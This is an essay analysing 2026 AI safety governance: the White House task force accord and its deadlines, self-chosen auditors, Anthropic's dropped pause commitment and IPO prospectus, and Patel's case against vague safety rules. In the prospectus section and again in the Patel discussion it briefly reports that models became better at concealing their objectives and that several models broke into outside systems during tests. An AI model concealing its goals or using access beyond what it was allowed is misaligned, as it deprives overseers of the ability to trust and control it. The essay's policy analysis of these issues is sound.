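It had no dates until 3 December, when company representatives met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the first deadlines.

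| Deadline | What each company should have |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | An internal safety team and an outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee to review whether it is keeping the accord |

Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on reporting by the American outlet Semafor, also noted that nobody had fully defined the "key areas" that companies must monitor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) pointed out that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

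A company that prefers laws to promises could still have signed the accord, because Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and the realistic alternative was probably nothing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu, while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for getting the companies to accept responsibility. The accord fits OpenAI's position better than Amodei's, since OpenAI had already proposed a voluntary arrangement in 2025.

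#### Whether dependence makes companies keep promises

Companies have only partly kept earlier promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration. The average score was just over half overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than they published, particularly on security.

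Dependence on officials could make companies more likely to keep their promises, because the government can delay a permit or cancel a contract if a company breaks its word, even when the promise has no legal force. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company with billions of dollars of data centres waiting for permits has good reason to take that warning seriously.

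But officials will punish only the failures they notice and care about. They can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but not whether the auditor is any good. Trump has praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", so he also has a political interest in the accord looking successful. The companies will therefore probably meet the deadlines, but meeting them is weak evidence that their models will be safer.

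The accord calls for independent auditors, but the companies will choose and pay them, which is a particular weakness. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

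Relying on officials' displeasure also lets officials choose whom to punish. When nobody has defined the "key areas", an official could accuse almost any company of neglecting one. A company on good terms with the White House might get more time, while a critic might lose a contract. Dependence on the government can therefore make companies better at pleasing officials but no better at keeping their promises.

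Laws can make some voluntary promises enforceable without this problem. California's SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for not following those frameworks. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish and explain the change. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs government involvement.

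### Limits that companies sell and limits they keep

Once a company writes a safety limit into a contract, the customer can offer more business in exchange for dropping it. For example, Google agreed to adjust its filters at the Pentagon's request. The people a limit protects, such as Americans whose data an agency might search, have no part in the negotiation.

Bargaining can strengthen a limit as well as weaken it. OpenAI's amended agreement with the Pentagon, for example, protected Americans better than the first version. Some limits should also vary between customers, since a cyber-defence agency needs help with malicious code that a public chatbot should refuse to give. A negotiated limit is evidence of weak commitment only if the company gives up something it still thinks is necessary.

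A publicly announced limit is harder to trade away because customers and employees will notice if the company drops it. Dropping it can also be unpopular. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans supported AI companies that limit how the military uses their models as wanted the military to have unrestricted use. This may help explain why Anthropic kept its red lines during the Pentagon dispute.

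But publicity did not stop Anthropic from dropping one of its best-known safety commitments. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a set of published goals and a promise to grade itself against them. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

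According to the same article, Anthropic made the pause commitment when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it in place at $183 billion, and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion. The article does not claim that growth caused the change, and the dates can't show that it did, because Anthropic's competitors were also improving over the same period. No official is known to have wanted the commitment removed. Kaplan's explanation, that competition led to the change, is therefore the best supported, and he had little reason to invent it because it does not flatter the company.

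The two decisions differ in what Anthropic stood to lose. Keeping the red lines put government sales and some private customers at risk. A long pause could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier and most of its business as a result. Giving up the red lines under a public ultimatum would also have looked like surrender, whereas the company could present its new policy as an improvement. So publicity seems to protect a limit best when people can easily understand the limit and the company can survive the losses from keeping it.

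### How Anthropic's prospectus describes safety

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's "willingness to pay real costs for safety". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

The document is more candid about danger than this suggests. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that the concern exists within the company, as Nolan reported. It also says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mills noted another disclosure, that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

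Still, Mowshowitz has a point about tone. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A warning that AI "could" pose existential risks is much milder, because it would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

His complaint about the cost of safety is better founded. According to the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This allows the company to give up profit but doesn't specify how much it would. Delaware law gives directors wide freedom in how they balance these interests, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the requirement.

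Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic says its success depends on having the best models and, in a passage Mills quotes, warns that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it without waiting for its competitors, but would adopt the rest of its proposal for slowing frontier development only if the whole industry did.

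There is some evidence against him. The prospectus describes the Pentagon dispute, in which taking a safety position hurt Anthropic, although the law would have required the company to disclose the dispute anyway. Rijo reported that on 2 November the company also added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

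Investors can learn little from these disclosures about what managers would do under pressure. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors ask whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target. The filing can name those people, but investors would only find out whether they keep that power if the company had a bad quarter.

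### Whether safety rules would give officials a weapon

Anthropic has argued for binding AI rules while officials were using older laws against it. Dwarkesh Patel thought this was naive. His argument in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* has four main premises:

1. AI safety rules rely on vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk".
2. The government of the day will decide what those terms mean.
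3. Some governments will use them against companies or models that displease them.
4. So much of the economy and public life will run on AI that this power would be enormous.

He concludes that a general AI regulator would be too dangerous. A government could call a model "manipulative" because it told users that a tariff was a mistake, or a security threat because it refused to help with surveillance. He would prefer to ban destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and to pass laws limiting what governments may do with AI.

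The events of 2026 strongly support the third premise. The second is too strong, since courts also interpret laws. But the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work showed how generously judges may read a vague one. The first depends on the law. SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk is too specific for an official to apply honestly to a chatbot's opinion of tariffs, because the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

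The argument's weakest point is its assumption that officials would have less power over AI companies without AI safety laws. The June export controls, for example, relied on existing law, which would remain in place if no AI law passed. A new law could even reduce officials' discretion if it required them to use its procedures instead of the older ones. But if it only added another power, Patel would be right to worry.

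Patel's alternative of banning harmful uses of AI also leaves a gap. A ban on cyberattacks punishes people who use AI to carry them out, but Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during the company's own tests, without anyone intending it. Such a ban may come too late to prevent dangers that arise before customers use a model. Patel accepts that companies face a collective-action problem, because safeguards slow down whoever adopts them, and that some regulation may be inevitable. He admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government would not be tempted to abuse.

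The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who wanted government control of AI but objected when the Pentagon tried to exercise it. In the best-known reply, Robert Wiblin answered that supporting oversight does not mean accepting its abuse. Someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets in an emergency and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't defeat Patel's argument, which Wiblin was not responding to. Patel predicts that the fire chief will start collecting bribes and thinks we should take that into account before creating the job. He doesn't accuse supporters of regulation of inconsistency. Wiblin accepts that a decision-making process can be right in general and still produce a harmful result in a particular case. The remaining question is whether a rule can be designed to stop dangerous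 models without giving officials much room to punish their critics.

Three features would help.

A rule should define its terms narrowly, listing the harms it covers and setting measurable thresholds, as SB 53 does. It should also state that a model's opinions, or its refusal to help with a government task, can't count as a danger. But a narrow list may miss a new kind of harm, so legislators would have to update it.

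Officials should give written reasons and prove their case to a judge. In an emergency they could act first, but their order would expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. The June export controls lasted 18 days, and the Commerce Department began to relax them on the fourteenth. A time limit might not have brought Anthropic's models back much sooner, but the government would have had to explain its reasons to a judge to keep the remaining restrictions.

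Officials who choose an AI company's evaluators can pick ones who will find fault with a critic, while a company that chooses its own can pick lenient ones. A law could instead license a pool of evaluators, assign them at random and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Officials would then have to rely on technical findings from evaluators they had not selected.

These features would not stop an official from quietly threatening a company's partners, but they would address most of Patel's worry about the rule itself. The White House accord lacks the first two, since its terms are undefined and there is no legal order for a court to review. Someone who fears that officials will abuse vague safety rules should therefore worry about vague voluntary promises too.

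### Companies of similar size

Size and dependence alone do not determine what companies say about safety. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had valuations of more than $1 trillion or were seeking them, and both needed chips, electricity and the goodwill of the same administration. Yet OpenAI asked for relief from state rules while Anthropic endorsed California's, and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term, which Anthropic refused.

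Their histories explain some of this. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and they attracted employees and customers who cared about safety. OpenAI has far more consumers, who may mind refused requests more than businesses do. These differences are also incentives, because they affect what each company would lose by changing its position, but they have little to do with size.

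When the companies wrote to the White House in March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at more than twice as much as Anthropic, so Anthropic's smaller size might have explained why it did not ask for the same relief. Its valuation has since risen from about $60 billion to nearly $1 trillion. As it grew, it dropped its commitment to pause and circulated a federal bill that safety advocates thought too weak. But it still asks for binding rules, and its chief executive still says publicly that a voluntary accord is not enough.
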